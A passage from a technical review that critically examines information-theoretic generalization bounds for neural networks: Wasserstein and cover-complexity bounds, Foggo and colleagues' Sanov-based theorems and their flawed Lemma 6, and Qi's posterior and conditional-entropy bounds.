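With every local loss set to L, the bound adds the same amount to every network's training error: 36.7 points for random pixel cells, 32.0 for the ResNet-18 features and 26.5 for the validation clusters. (Some rows for the RegNet and ViT networks differ, apparently because the published table has values in the wrong order.) The bound therefore ranks networks by training error alone. ViT L/16 V1 gets the best bound of the 30, although more than half of the others have a lower test error.

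A more serious problem is that, to bound the second sum, the proof conditions on the trained network and then treats the training examples in each cell as fresh independent draws with average loss a_i. That is correct for a network fixed in advance, but not for one fitted to those examples. The theorem itself fails for the memorising network, which has a training error of 0 and a risk of 99.9% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The theorem would bound its risk by 26.5%. The theorem does hold for a network fixed in advance, but in that case Hoeffding's inequality adds only 0.12 points to the training error on the same images. The values in the table are all above the test errors, but they are not guarantees.

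The local terms do not fix the approach. For six networks, Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.986 between test error and the sum of a_i · √(n_i/n). But they estimated the a_i from validation images, so this sum is a weighted total of held-out errors. It is also 10 to 12 times the test error for all six networks. When they computed the whole addition from training data instead, its correlation with test error fell from 0.99 to 0.79, about the same as the correlation for training error alone.

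Bounds that keep a smoothness term are higher or harder to compute. Than and Phan estimated two of them using validation images. For ResNet-50, which has a test error of 24%, the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues was 141% and the bound from *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* was 52%. These bounds cannot be computed from training examples alone, because they depend on how the loss behaves at other points in each cell.

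### Wasserstein distance

Another repair replaces relative entropy with a distance that depends on how far apart the examples are. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P̂, P) is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P̂ into P. If every training input lies close to the region of P it represents, W₁ is small, even though the two distributions share no outcomes. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, point to this advantage over relative entropy and total variation.

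Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz with constant c, so that it changes by at most c per unit of distance. Moving probability over an average distance W₁ then changes the average loss by at most c · W₁, which gives

|gap| ≤ c · W₁(P̂, P).

The bound holds uniformly for all losses with constant c, and some function with that constant attains it. It does not cover the zero-one loss, but one can instead use a loss that rises gradually from 0 to 1 near the decision boundary and is never below the zero-one loss.

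How fast W₁ shrinks depends on the dimension d of the inputs. Each of the n training inputs represents 1/n of the probability, and a region with that probability is about n^(−1/d) wide. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (2021) proves that W₁ has this order when d is at least 3 and the density lies between two positive constants. For 784 pixels and 60,000 images, n^(−1/d) is 0.986. At this rate, 60,000 images reduce the distance by only about 1.4% compared with a single image, and halving it again would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images, which is also the number of cells when each pixel has two bins.

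Real images do not fill the space of possible pixel values. Weed and Bach show that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the distribution, which can be far lower than the number of pixels, and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) makes the same point. If digits varied in only 15 independent ways, n^(−1/d) would be 0.48, and halving the distance would take about 33,000 times as many images. Even this rate is far slower than the n^(−1/2) rate for a single classifier fixed in advance, because W₁ bounds the gap for every function with the same Lipschitz constant at once.

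The constant c depends on the trained network. For a standard network, the product of the largest stretching factors of its weight matrices limits c, but that product can grow exponentially with depth. Training can also enforce smoothness. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) studies classifiers trained to withstand small changes to their inputs and bounds their gap by a constant times W₁. This constant depends on how the training penalises those changes, but W₁ still converges slowly.

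### Cover complexity

Jin, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the generalization error in deep learning in terms of data distribution*, had earlier combined a distance between sample and source with the smoothness of the network. They draw a ball of radius r around every training input, take the probability that a new input falls in one of the balls, and average it over all radii from 0 to √d. The result is the total cover ρ. Their theorem covers networks that give the correct label of every training example a probability above 1/2, and it states that

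risk ≤ √d · (1 − ρ) / δ,

where δ, in this formula only, is a distance within which neither the true label nor the network's prediction can change too much.

The numerator is the average distance from a new input to the nearest training input, so it is also a lower limit on the Wasserstein distance between the sampled and the true inputs. For MNIST, ρ is 0.848, which makes the average distance 4.26. The bound is below 1 only if δ is larger than that. Jin and colleagues also prove that the smoothness part of δ is at most half the distance between the two closest training inputs with different labels. A non-vacuous bound would thus require all of the roughly 1.6 billion pairs of digits with different labels to be more than 8.5 apart, which is implausible because that is twice the average distance from a new digit to its nearest neighbour.

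Their approach works better as an empirical measure of difficulty. Cover complexity divides 1 − ρ by a measure of how much better the training inputs of a class cover their own class than the others. It is 1.4 for MNIST and 10.2 for CIFAR-10, and the best fully connected networks in their tests had error rates of 1% and 45% on these data sets, respectively. Across 15 variants of image data sets, the error divided by the square root of the number of classes was close to 0.014 times the cover complexity, with an R² of 0.92. Jin and colleagues offer this relation as a conjecture.

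MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly equal total covers (0.848 and 0.833), so almost all of the difference between them comes from the separation of the classes. When Jin and colleagues gave the MNIST images random labels, the absolute value of the cover complexity rose to about 300 or more, although the images, and so their distance from the source, had not changed.

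## Foggo and colleagues: Sanov's theorem applied to a trained network

Sanov's theorem still works for continuous inputs when it is applied to a set of distributions that includes some with densities. In *Asymptotic Finite Sample Information Losses in Neural Classifiers*, Foggo, Yu and colleagues (2019) build such a set from the training procedure. They ask which data distributions would lead training to produce a bad classifier, and how far the nearest of these is from P.

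### The average distance δ̄

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y for input x, and q(y|x) the probability that the trained network gives it. Foggo and colleagues measure the network's error by the total variation distance between the two, averaged over new inputs:

δ̄ = E[ ½ · Σ |p(y|X) − q(y|X)| ], summed over the labels y.

If every input has one correct label, the distance at an input is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong labels, so δ̄ is the risk for the loss 1 − q(y|x). When inputs can have several labels, choosing the network's most probable label gives an error rate at most 2δ̄ above the lowest possible. A low error rate does not imply a small δ̄. A network that assigns every correct label a probability of 0.51 makes no mistakes, but its δ̄ is 0.49.

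So δ̄ describes the risk, not the generalization gap, and the training error has to enter separately. Foggo and colleagues also show that when each input has one correct label, δ̄ is at most the square root of half the average logarithmic loss on new data. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small δ̄.

### Information losses

The paper aimed to settle a question about hidden layers, which turn the input X into a representation Z. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about X. It is the relative entropy between the joint distribution of X and Z and the product of their separate distributions. According to the information bottleneck principle, a good representation has a high I(Y;Z) and a low I(X;Z), so it keeps what helps to predict the label Y and discards the rest. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) applied this idea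 to deep networks and concluded that such compression is necessary for generalization.

Behind that conclusion was an older bound, which Foggo and colleagues take from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*. It limits the error in the estimated label information to the order of

√( |Y| / (2n) ) · 2^I(X;Z),

where |Y| is the number of labels. With ten labels and 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.022. At 8 bits the formula already gives 5.7 bits, although ten labels carry at most 3.3. At 21 bits it gives about 47,000.

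Theorem 1 of Foggo and colleagues replaces the exponential with a product:

|I(Y;Z) − Î(Y;Z)| ≤ δ̄ · I(X;Z) + h(δ̄).

Here Î is the information that Z would carry about the labels if they followed q instead of p, and h(δ) = −δ · log₂ δ − (1 − δ) · log₂(1 − δ). For 21 bits and a δ̄ of 0.02, the bound is 0.56 bits.

The proof draws two labels for each input, one from p and one from q, so that they agree as often as possible. They differ with probability δ̄. When they agree, both models contribute the same information. The first term comes from the cases where they differ, and the second accounts for the information in knowing whether they agree.

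The theorem is false in general, because the inputs on which the labels disagree can carry more information than average. Suppose that one of ten labels has probability 90% and the other nine share the rest equally. Each label has a single possible input, Z is a copy of the input, and the network always predicts the common label. Then δ̄ is 0.1. The true I(Y;Z) is 0.786 bits and the network's is zero, so the loss is 0.786 bits, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.548 bits.

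The proof does support a weaker result, in which I(X;Z) is calculated with each input weighted by how much p and q disagree on it. In the example, this weighting raises I(X;Z) to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the bound becomes exactly 0.786. The two versions coincide when the network's errors are spread evenly over the inputs, but they can differ a lot when the network fails mainly on rare classes.

### Training as a continuous map

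Theorem 1 is useful only if δ̄ is small, a condition Foggo and colleagues address with Sanov's theorem. They treat training as a map F that takes any distribution Q of input-label pairs and returns a classifier. Ordinary training applies F to P̂, but F is also defined for distributions with densities, which amount to infinitely large training sets. Let Γ be the set of Q for which F(Q) has a δ̄ of at least ε. Training on the sample gives a bad classifier exactly when P̂ is in Γ.

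If F were discontinuous, P might lie on the boundary of Γ, and Sanov's theorem would then predict no decay, as it does for the set that the basic bound needs. Continuity rules this out because it ensures that Γ contains its boundary.

Whether a function of a distribution is continuous depends on which distributions count as close. In the weak topology, two distributions are close if they give nearly equal averages for any finite list of bounded continuous functions, so moving one training example slightly is a small change. The τ-topology allows all bounded measurable functions, including discontinuous ones, which makes continuity easier to satisfy.

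Theorem 2 shows that gradient descent is continuous in the weak topology if it starts from fixed weights and runs for a fixed number of steps. The gradients must also be bounded and continuous in the data, and the network's outputs may change at most in proportion to the change in its weights. Each step moves the weights by the gradient averaged over the data, so close distributions lead to close weights. The proof repeats this argument for each step. The theorem does not cover randomly chosen batches or training that continues until the error reaches zero.

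Continuity is a strong assumption. As n grows, P̂ approaches P in these topologies, so a continuous F must approach the classifier it would learn from P itself. The memorising network violates this. With continuous inputs, it guesses on almost every new input however large the sample, but training on P itself would give it the right labels everywhere. The assumption therefore already implies that enough data will remove the effect of sampling, and Sanov's theorem gives the rate.

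### Theorem 3 step by step

Besides continuity, Theorem 3 has two conditions on how well the network fits Q. At every input that Q can produce, the network's label probabilities must be closer to Q's than to P's. Their average distance from Q's, under Q, must be at most ζ. The conclusion is

Pr( δ̄ ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −n · (2ε² − 4ζ) + o(n) ),

where o(n) is any term that becomes negligible when divided by n.

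By Sanov's theorem, the exponent is at least the smallest D(Q‖P) in Γ. The proof looks for a lower limit on it and starts with the chain rule, conditioning on the inputs:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[ D(Q_Y|X‖P_Y|X) ].

Pinsker's inequality limits the second term from below by twice the squared distance between Q's and P's label probabilities at each input. Let δ(x) be the network's distance from P at x, and t(x) its distance from Q. The distance between Q and P is then at least δ(x) − t(x), which the first condition keeps from being negative. Twice its square is at least 2δ(x)² − 4t(x), and the average of t under Q is at most ζ. So

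D(Q‖P) ≥ D(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[ 2δ(X)² ] − 4ζ.

Q can make the middle term small by giving little probability to the inputs on which the network is bad, but this makes Q_X differ from P_X and raises the first term. The best compromise has a known value, which Lemma 5 derives:

D(Q‖P) ≥ −ln E_P[ exp(−2δ(X)²) ] − 4ζ.

For every Q in Γ, the average of δ(X) under P is at least ε. The final 2ε² is supposed to follow from this by Lemma 6, the claim that E[exp(−2f²)] is at most exp(−2 · E[f]²) for every f between 0 and 1.

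### The error in Lemma 6

Lemma 6 is wrong. If f is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, E[exp(−2f²)] is 0.371, which exceeds the lemma's bound of exp(−2 · 0.75²) = 0.325. The proof uses a sharpened form of Jensen's inequality, which requires the largest value of 1/(2x²) for x between e⁻² and 1. That is 27.3, at x = e⁻², but the proof uses the smallest value, 0.5. The proof also wrongly assumes that the variance of f² is never larger than the variance of f. In this example the variance of f² is 0.141 and that of f is 0.063.

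The damage to Theorem 3 is small. The function exp(−2t²) is concave for t below 0.5 and convex above it. For a given mean ε of f, the largest possible E[exp(−2f²)] therefore lies on this curve up to ε ≈ 0.299, and the lemma holds there for every f. For larger ε, it lies on the straight line that touches the curve at t ≈ 0.299 and meets it again at t = 1, so the correct replacement for 2ε² is very nearly −ln(1.135 − ε). This is 0.454 instead of 0.5 at ε = 0.5, and 0.954 instead of 1.125 at ε = 0.75. The reduction is never more than about 15%, so Theorem 3 still gives exponential decay.

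The paper appeared in a journal as *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers From Sampling* (2020). Neither its abstract nor that of Foggo's dissertation, *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers With Applications to Training Data Selection Strategies*, mentions a correction. The dissertation's abstract repeats the claim that the bounds are much tighter than existing ones.

### What ζ and o(n) conceal

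The exponent is positive only if ε exceeds √(2ζ), so even when ζ is 0.01, the theorem gives no useful bound for ε below 0.14.

ζ also differs from the training error that a practitioner observes, because the proof applies the condition to every Q in Γ. No continuous learner can satisfy the condition with a small ζ for all distributions. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the two labels alternate in narrow stripes. As the stripes get narrower, this distribution approaches one in which the labels are coin flips, so a continuous learner must return nearly the same classifier for both. Any such classifier is, on average, about 1/2 away from the striped labels. A ζ that covers all distributions is therefore at least 1/2, which makes the exponent negative for every ε below 1.

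The argument also works under a weaker condition. Only the distribution in Γ nearest to P determines the rate, so it is enough that the network would fit that distribution well. But nobody knows which distribution that is, and a low error on the actual sample does not show that the network would fit it well.

The o(n) term is a bigger problem. Consider again the 10 million equally likely images with ten labels, and a learner that stores the labels it has seen and gives each label a probability of 0.1 on any other image. (Very slight smoothing makes this learner continuous.) δ̄ is at least 0.1 whenever at least a ninth of the images are unseen. In the limit, the probability of this is multiplied by e^(−0.118) with each new example, so it shrinks faster than the e^(−0.02) in Theorem 3 requires. But with 10,000 examples, at least 99.9% of the images are unseen, and δ̄ is certain to be about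 0.9. Without its o(n) term, Theorem 3 would put the probability that δ̄ is at least 0.1 at e^(−200).

The missing factor is the number of ways to choose which ninth of the images is unseen, roughly e^(3.5 million). It does not grow with n, so it disappears from the rate, but this learner still needs about 22 million examples before δ̄ typically falls below 0.1. A neural network's complexity can disappear from the rate in the same way.

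### Theorem 4 and the unknown k(m′)

Foggo and colleagues recognise that the o(n) term may be large, and Theorem 4 is meant to control it. It requires continuity in the weak topology, a bounded and closed input space, and a density that is positive everywhere. Its bound on Pr(δ̄ ≥ ε) is the smallest value, over all whole numbers m′, of

2^(m′|Y|) · exp( −2n · ( (ε − 2k(m′)/√m′)² − 4ζ ) + 2k(m′)/√m′ ).

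The proof replaces the average over all inputs with an average over m′ reference inputs. At each one, the learned probability of each label can be above or below the true one, which gives the 2^(m′|Y|) combinations. k(m′) measures how well the reference inputs represent the rest. A few may be enough for a simple model, but a flexible network can behave well on them and badly in between, so the bound still depends on the network's complexity through k(m′).

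The theorem guarantees only that k(m′) is at most √m′. This guarantee does not help, because it allows 2k(m′)/√m′ to be as large as 2, while ε is at most 1. The proof also treats a certain set of distributions as convex, which would follow if the training map were linear. Linearity would mean that training on an equal mixture of two data sets gives the average of the two separately trained classifiers. Neural networks do not behave this way, and the theorem does not list linearity as an assumption.

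### The experiments

Foggo and colleagues first evaluate their formulas on a toy problem, without training a network. The problem has ten equally common labels and 21 bits of input entropy, which they consider similar to MNIST. They assume that the best representation carries log₂ 10 · (1 − exp(−I(X;Z)/2)) bits about the label, and subtract the loss that their bounds allow. Compressing the input then helps little or not at all with 10,000 or 5,000 examples, but helps a lot with 2,000. The older bound predicts a clear optimum at about 5 bits even for 10,000 examples. Under the new bounds, compression also helps when the inputs have much higher entropy.

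These curves are based on the assumption that ζ and k(m′) are both about zero. The best m′ is then 1, and Theorem 4 reduces to 2^|Y| · exp(−2nε²). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it limits δ̄ to 0.022. The direct bound on the frequencies of ten labels gives the same figure from almost the same formula. The toy calculation therefore amounts to assuming that a network learns the label probabilities for every image as accurately as one can estimate the overall label frequencies from a sample.

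This omission makes a large difference on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The simplified formula limits δ̄ to 0.010, but a network that has fitted those labels and is equally confident on new images has a δ̄ of about 0.9.

The second experiment uses four data sets from OpenML, a public repository, and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Foggo and colleagues compare the mean δ̄ − ζ of ten runs with the 50% confidence bound from Theorem 4. They model k(m′) as a constant times a power of m′ and fit the constant and the exponent to the results for the smallest training set. The bound then follows the measured values as the training set grows. As they acknowledge, this tests only the shape of the curve, because the fit sets the bound's height.

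To test Theorem 1, Foggo and colleagues train fully connected networks with one hidden layer of varying size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They keep dropout on permanently at a rate of 0.7, which makes Z random, and estimate I(X;Z) with a second neural network. The bound is close to the measured loss at every layer size. But it uses the true δ̄ rather than a limit from Theorem 4, so computing it requires held-out data.

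Some of this agreement results from how the loss is calculated. Foggo and colleagues derive the label information from the validation error rate e, using Fano's inequality, rather than measuring it directly. For ten equally common labels, the "measured" loss is then h(e) + e · log₂ 9. A confident network has a δ̄ close to e, so the bound has nearly the same form, with I(X;Z) in place of log₂ 9.

### Later work on compression

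The toy problem was meant to resolve a dispute. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit the labels and then compress their inputs, and linked the second phase to generalization. Saxe and colleagues replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that compression depends mostly on the activation function. Networks with tanh units compressed because these units level off at both ends, whereas networks with ReLU units, which level off only at one end, did not. Foggo and colleagues suggested that compression is not worth it on easy data sets with enough examples.

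That explanation does not fit the comparison, since the two kinds of network differed on the same data. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that even among ReLU networks, some compress and others don't when their initial weights differ. The number of examples and the entropy of the inputs cannot account for this. A bound also limits only what a representation could achieve, and nothing in the theory implies that training moves toward the optimum.

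The evidence linking compression to generalization also weakened. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 studies. Six observed compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Two supported a causal link between compression and generalization, and six argued against one. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes linear networks that generalize very differently even though none compresses, and nonlinear networks that compress whether or not they generalize.

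Much of the reported compression may have been tighter clustering of Z rather than a loss of information. Geiger explains that I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs in deterministic networks with many common activation functions. Estimates made by binning Z are finite, but they mostly reflect how tightly Z clusters. An infinite I(X;Z) makes the bound in Theorem 1 vacuous whenever δ̄ is above zero, which is why the experiments needed dropout. Ordinary dropout, which only switches units on and off, does not solve this for continuous inputs, because there are only finitely many on-off patterns. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying the units by continuous noise makes I(X;Z) finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier result for ReLU. In about 500 trained models,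 they found that low mutual information did not reliably go with tight clusters, and the correlation changed sign under some training settings.

Later work gives more support to the move from an exponential to a milder dependence on I(X;Z). Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove that if the layers that produce Z are fixed independently of the training data, the generalization gap is at most of the order of √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n), up to logarithmic factors. Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z contains about the input beyond what the label reveals. If the layers are trained on the same data, the bound needs another term for the information they contain about the training set. Without this term, the bound would fail for a network that memorises its training labels but still has a compressed representation.

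*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the added term is at most the expected length of a code for the network's weights. Foggo and colleagues claimed to bound δ̄ without any further dependence on model complexity, but these later bounds for trained layers explicitly include that dependence.

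## Qi: uncertainty about the true distribution given the sample

Foggo and colleagues built the training procedure into Sanov's theorem, which reintroduced the network's complexity through terms that nobody can compute. Binchuan Qi of Tongji University in Shanghai leaves training out of the bound. In three papers, two of them with Wei Gong and Li Li, Qi starts from the sample and asks how far the true distribution is likely to be from it.

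### A probability over true distributions

Theorem 2 of *Error Bounds of Supervised Classification from Information-Theoretic Perspective* is one step away from the basic bound. Since |gap| is at most L · √(D(P̂‖P)/2), a gap of ε or more requires a relative entropy of at least 2ε²/L². Markov's inequality limits how probable that is:

Pr( |gap| ≥ ε ) ≤ L² · E[ D(P̂‖P) ] / (2ε²).

The same inequality gave the weakest bound for ten labels, but there the mean was over possible samples from a fixed P. Here the mean is over the true distributions that could have produced the given sample. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible P, chosen before anyone sees the data. Bayes's theorem combines the prior with the sample into a posterior, which gives more weight to those P that make the sample more probable.

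The risk of a trained network is usually hard to bound because the network depends on the training examples. Fixing the sample removes this obstacle, since the network is then fixed too and only P remains random. However, the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. For the one P that a practitioner faces, the bound can fail far more often than the formula implies.

The theorem also states that the counts nP̂ follow a multinomial distribution given P, which describes how samples vary for a fixed P. If the expectation is taken over these samples, no prior is needed. Paninski's limit of (k − 1)/n then applies and gives the earlier bound of 0.095 for ten labels and 10,000 examples.

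### The expectation under a uniform prior

Theorem 2 leaves the prior open. Qi, Gong and Li (2024), in *Probability Distribution Learning Framework and Its Application in Deep Learning*, choose a uniform one, under which all distributions over the k possible outcomes are equally likely at the start. They call this the equal-probability hypothesis and take it from statistical physics. It gives the expectation a simple form. If outcome z occurs n_z times in the sample, and S(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, then

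E[ D(P̂‖P) ] = S(n + k − 1) − Σ P̂(z) · ( S(n_z) − ln P̂(z) ).

For a loss between 0 and 1, this formula and Theorem 2 give the following values:

| Sample | E[D(P̂‖P)], in nats | Bound on the gap, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels, 1,000 examples of each | 0.00045 | 0.067 |
| Ten labels, 9,901 examples of one and 11 of each other | 0.00046 | 0.068 |
| Ten labels, all 10,000 examples of one | 0.00090 | 0.095 |
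| 160 input-label pairs, 10,000 examples spread evenly | 0.0078 | 0.28 |
| 60,000 distinct images of 784 binary pixels, ten labels | 534 | 73 |

For balanced labels, the bound of 0.067 is three times the 0.022 from the direct bound on the L1 distance. The looseness again comes from Markov's inequality rather than the posterior, since the chi-squared approximation of 0.021 applies to the posterior too. Markov's inequality gives a failure probability that shrinks like 1/ε² instead of exponentially, so at a failure probability of one in a million, Theorem 2 limits the gap only to 15.

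The bound is vacuous for the images at every confidence level. More data hardly helps, because each doubling of the training set lowers the expectation by only 0.69 nats as long as the images stay distinct. When no example repeats, Theorem 2 can rule out a gap of 1 only if there are fewer than about ten possible pairs per training example.

The formula also depends only on how often each outcome occurs. Replacing the labels of the 60,000 images with random ones leaves every count at one and the expectation at 534 nats. Yet a network that fits random labels has a gap of about 0.9, while one that fits the correct labels of handwritten digits has a gap of about 0.01. *Error Bounds of Supervised Classification from Information-Theoretic Perspective* opens by presenting this contrast as something a theory of generalization should explain.

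The uniform prior causes a more serious problem than a loose bound. Given the sample, the expected true probability of outcome z is (n_z + 1)/(n + k). With k around 10²³⁷, practically every new image lies outside the sample, and for such an image all ten labels have the same expected probability. Under the posterior, every classifier's risk is therefore almost exactly 0.9. The fully connected networks that Jin and colleagues trained on MNIST had error rates of about 1%, which this prior makes practically impossible. The prior does not assume that similar images tend to have the same label, so one image's label provides no evidence about another's.

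### Classification uncertainty and Sanov's theorem

The 2024 paper uses its bound to define a measure of data quality called classification uncertainty, C = E[D(P̂‖P)]/2. It proposes C as a guide to how far one can trust a training set, and recommends stronger regularization, such as a larger penalty on the weights, when C is high. The right-hand side of Theorem 2 equals L²C/ε², but Theorem 4, which states the final bound on the risk, has L²C/(2ε²), so a factor of 2 is missing. For ten balanced labels, this mistake would lower the 95% bound from 0.067 to 0.047.

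The first of Proposition 3's two parts is that C goes to zero as the sample grows. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior probability of P is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the sample under P. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of the sample under P decays like e^(−n · D(P̂‖P)), so in the limit only distributions very close to P̂ keep any posterior probability.

By the counting of types, the exact probability of a sample depends on P only through the factor e^(−n · D(P̂‖P)). The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times this factor for every n, so this step does not need a limit theorem. The factor could have given the bound a much thinner tail, but the proof uses it only to show that the mean goes to zero, without a rate, and then bounds the tail with Markov's inequality.

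The second part of Proposition 3 is that a more uniform sample means less uncertainty. The argument uses a lower and an upper bound on C. The upper bound contains the expected value of 1/P(z), summed over all outcomes. Under a uniform prior, this sum is infinite if the sample misses any outcome, so the bound cannot support the conclusion.

A direct calculation supports the claim only weakly. In the table, a training set with 99% of its examples in one class has almost the same expected relative entropy as a balanced one. Only the number of different outcomes in the sample makes a noticeable difference, and even a sample that contains one label out of ten has just twice the expected relative entropy of a balanced sample.

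### Model risk and fitting error

Theorem 4 of *Error Bounds of Supervised Classification from Information-Theoretic Perspective* splits the risk into more parts than the usual two. Imagine drawing a training input and then drawing its label from the network's own predicted probabilities. The model risk is the average loss on such pairs. For the logarithmic loss, it is the average entropy of the predictions, so it is low when the network is confident, rightly or wrongly. The fitting error is the absolute difference between the model risk and the empirical risk. By the triangle inequality,

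risk ≤ model risk + fitting error + |gap|.

This bound can never improve on the plain bound, empirical risk plus |gap|, because the sum of the model risk and the fitting error is at least as large as the empirical risk. The sum can be much larger. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every training image and divides the rest equally among nine other labels. Its empirical logarithmic loss is 0.105, while its model risk is 0.545 and its fitting error is 0.439, a total of 0.984.

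The split is meant to connect the risk to optimization. The paper bounds the fitting error using two quantities, F and G, which both involve the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. F grows with the gradient of the training loss, so gradient descent tends to reduce it. G covers the part of the prediction error that doesn't show up in that gradient. For each weight, the corresponding parts of F and G are proportional to the squared cosine and squared sine of the same angle, so F and G add up to the squared distance between the predicted and observed label probabilities, and the weights cancel out of the sum.

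The paper also argues that larger networks have a smaller G, because it treats the angles as random and the smallest of many random values tends to fall as their number grows. But G is a weighted average over all the weights, so it doesn't have to fall just because its smallest term does.

They tested this part of the theory on MNIST. They trained two kinds of network, one plain and one with residual blocks (which add a layer's input to its output), for one epoch, or one pass through the 60,000 training images. F and the test loss fell together in both. When they increased the depth from one block to four, the difference between the test loss and F shrank, which they interpret as a fall in G.

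The experiment does not test the bound on the gap. The authors leave out classification uncertainty because they take it to be constant for a given task, and look only at the fitting term. In a single epoch the network sees each image once and has little chance to memorise it, so the training and test losses should fall together. Training the same networks to fit random labels would have tested the bound, because the fitting term would go to zero while the test loss stayed high.

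### Learning error

Qi and colleagues make the posterior the target of learning as well. Their learning error is the squared distance between the network's label probabilities and the true ones, averaged over new inputs and over the posterior for P. If p(y|x) is now the network's prediction and P̄ the posterior mean of P, it separates into two terms:

learning error = E[ Var(P(·|X)) ] + E[ ‖P̄(·|X) − p(·|X)‖² ].

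The first term, which Qi and colleagues call uncertainty, measures how much the true label probabilities still vary under the posterior. It depends on the data and the prior but not on the network, so no network can have a learning error below it. The second term is the distance between the network's predictions and the best estimate from the posterior. They stress that anyone can compute both terms, whereas the risk depends on the unknown P.

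The prior causes the same problem when these quantities are computed for images. For an image outside the sample, the posterior mean is 0.1 for each of the ten labels, and the uncertainty is 0.082. A network that assigns each label a probability of 0.1 for every image matches this mean and has a learning error of 0.08. A network that classifies 99% of new digits correctly, and is fully confident about each, has a learning error of 0.98. If every image has one correct label, the actual squared distance from the truth is 0.90 for the first network and 0.02 for the second, so the learning error ranks them in the wrong order.

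The link between the learning error and ordinary training depends on Proposition 5.3, according to which the posterior mean approaches the empirical distribution as the sample grows. For large n, the proposition weights each candidate for the label probabilities at an input x by e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy from the observed label frequencies at x to the candidate. But only examples with exactly the input x are evidence about its labels, so the exponent should contain the number of those examples instead of n. If all training images are distinct, that number is 1 for each image, however large the training set is. After one example labelled "7", the posterior mean probability of "7" is 2/11, or about 0.18, while its empirical probability is 1. The uncertainty at that image has fallen only from 0.082 to 0.074.

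Qi and colleagues also derive an upper limit. They start from a classifier that always answers "positive" on data in which 99% of the examples are positive. It is 99% accurate and has no generalization gap, but it is useless. They therefore call a model effective if it fits the target label probabilities at least as well as a constant prediction equal to their average. For a model that is effective for P̄, Proposition 5.4 limits the second term of the learning error to 2 ln 2 · I(X;Y), with the mutual information in bits and calculated under P̄. Most of this follows from the definition, which limits that term to the constant prediction's error. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that error by the mutual information.

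They conclude that a stronger correlation between inputs and labels leads to a larger generalization gap. An upper bound cannot establish this, and this one is too loose to suggest much. With ten equally common labels and one correct label per image, the mutual information is 3.32 bits and the bound is 4.6, but the squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2.

The experiments again track the fitting error during training, using four small architectures on MNIST and the standard network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They give no value for the learning error or the uncertainty, although both are supposed to be computable.

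### Bounds from conditional entropy

In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) drops the prior and no longer uses relative entropy to measure the distance between sample and source. The theory covers the Fenchel–Young losses, which include the squared error and the logarithmic loss. Its bounds use the network's largest possible loss γ over all inputs and labels. For the logarithmic loss, γ = ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest probability the network gives any label on any input.

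The other ingredient is conditional entropy. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, and it is zero if each input has only one label. A hat marks quantities calculated from the sample. If the network's output f(X) merges inputs that have different labels, some information about the labels disappears. Qi calls the increase from Ĥ(Y|X) to Ĥ(Y|f(X)) the relative information loss. When the risk is at least as large as the empirical risk, Theorem 20 states for the logarithmic loss that

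gap ≤ γ − Ĥ(Y|X) − relative information loss.

When the risk is smaller, the size of the gap has the same limit with the true distribution in place of the sample. These bounds are deterministic, which means that they hold for every sample, even one whose examples are not independent. Corollary 21 rewrites the first case as

gap ≤ ln(1/p_min) − Ĥ(Y) + Î(X;Y) − relative information loss.

Qi infers that smoother predictions, noisier labels and more information loss help generalization, and that high mutual information between inputs and labels harms it.

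The proof requires little of the data. The risk cannot exceed the largest possible loss γ. The empirical risk cannot be lower than Ĥ(Y|f(X)), since no prediction based on the output can do better on the sample. Subtracting the second limit from the first gives the theorem. Adding the empirical risk to the resulting bound gives at least γ, so the deterministic bound is always vacuous as a bound on the risk.

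For a network that separates all its training images and never gives a label a probability below one in a million, the bound on the gap is 13.8 nats, while guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. With balanced labels, the bound is zero for a network that gives each label a probability of 0.1 on every image. This is correct because such a network has no gap, but it has also learned nothing. Random labels do not change Ĥ(Y|X) when the images are distinct, so the entropy terms cannot be used to tell random labels from correct ones.

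Qi suggests monitoring the quantities in these bounds during training, as a supplement to test sets. Qi sees it as an advantage that they require only the model and the training data and do not assume that a test set represents the real world. But p_min is a minimum over all possible inputs, and finding it for images would mean searching about 10²³⁶ of them. The bound still holds if the distribution changes, but only because it already allows for the network performing as badly as possible on every new example.

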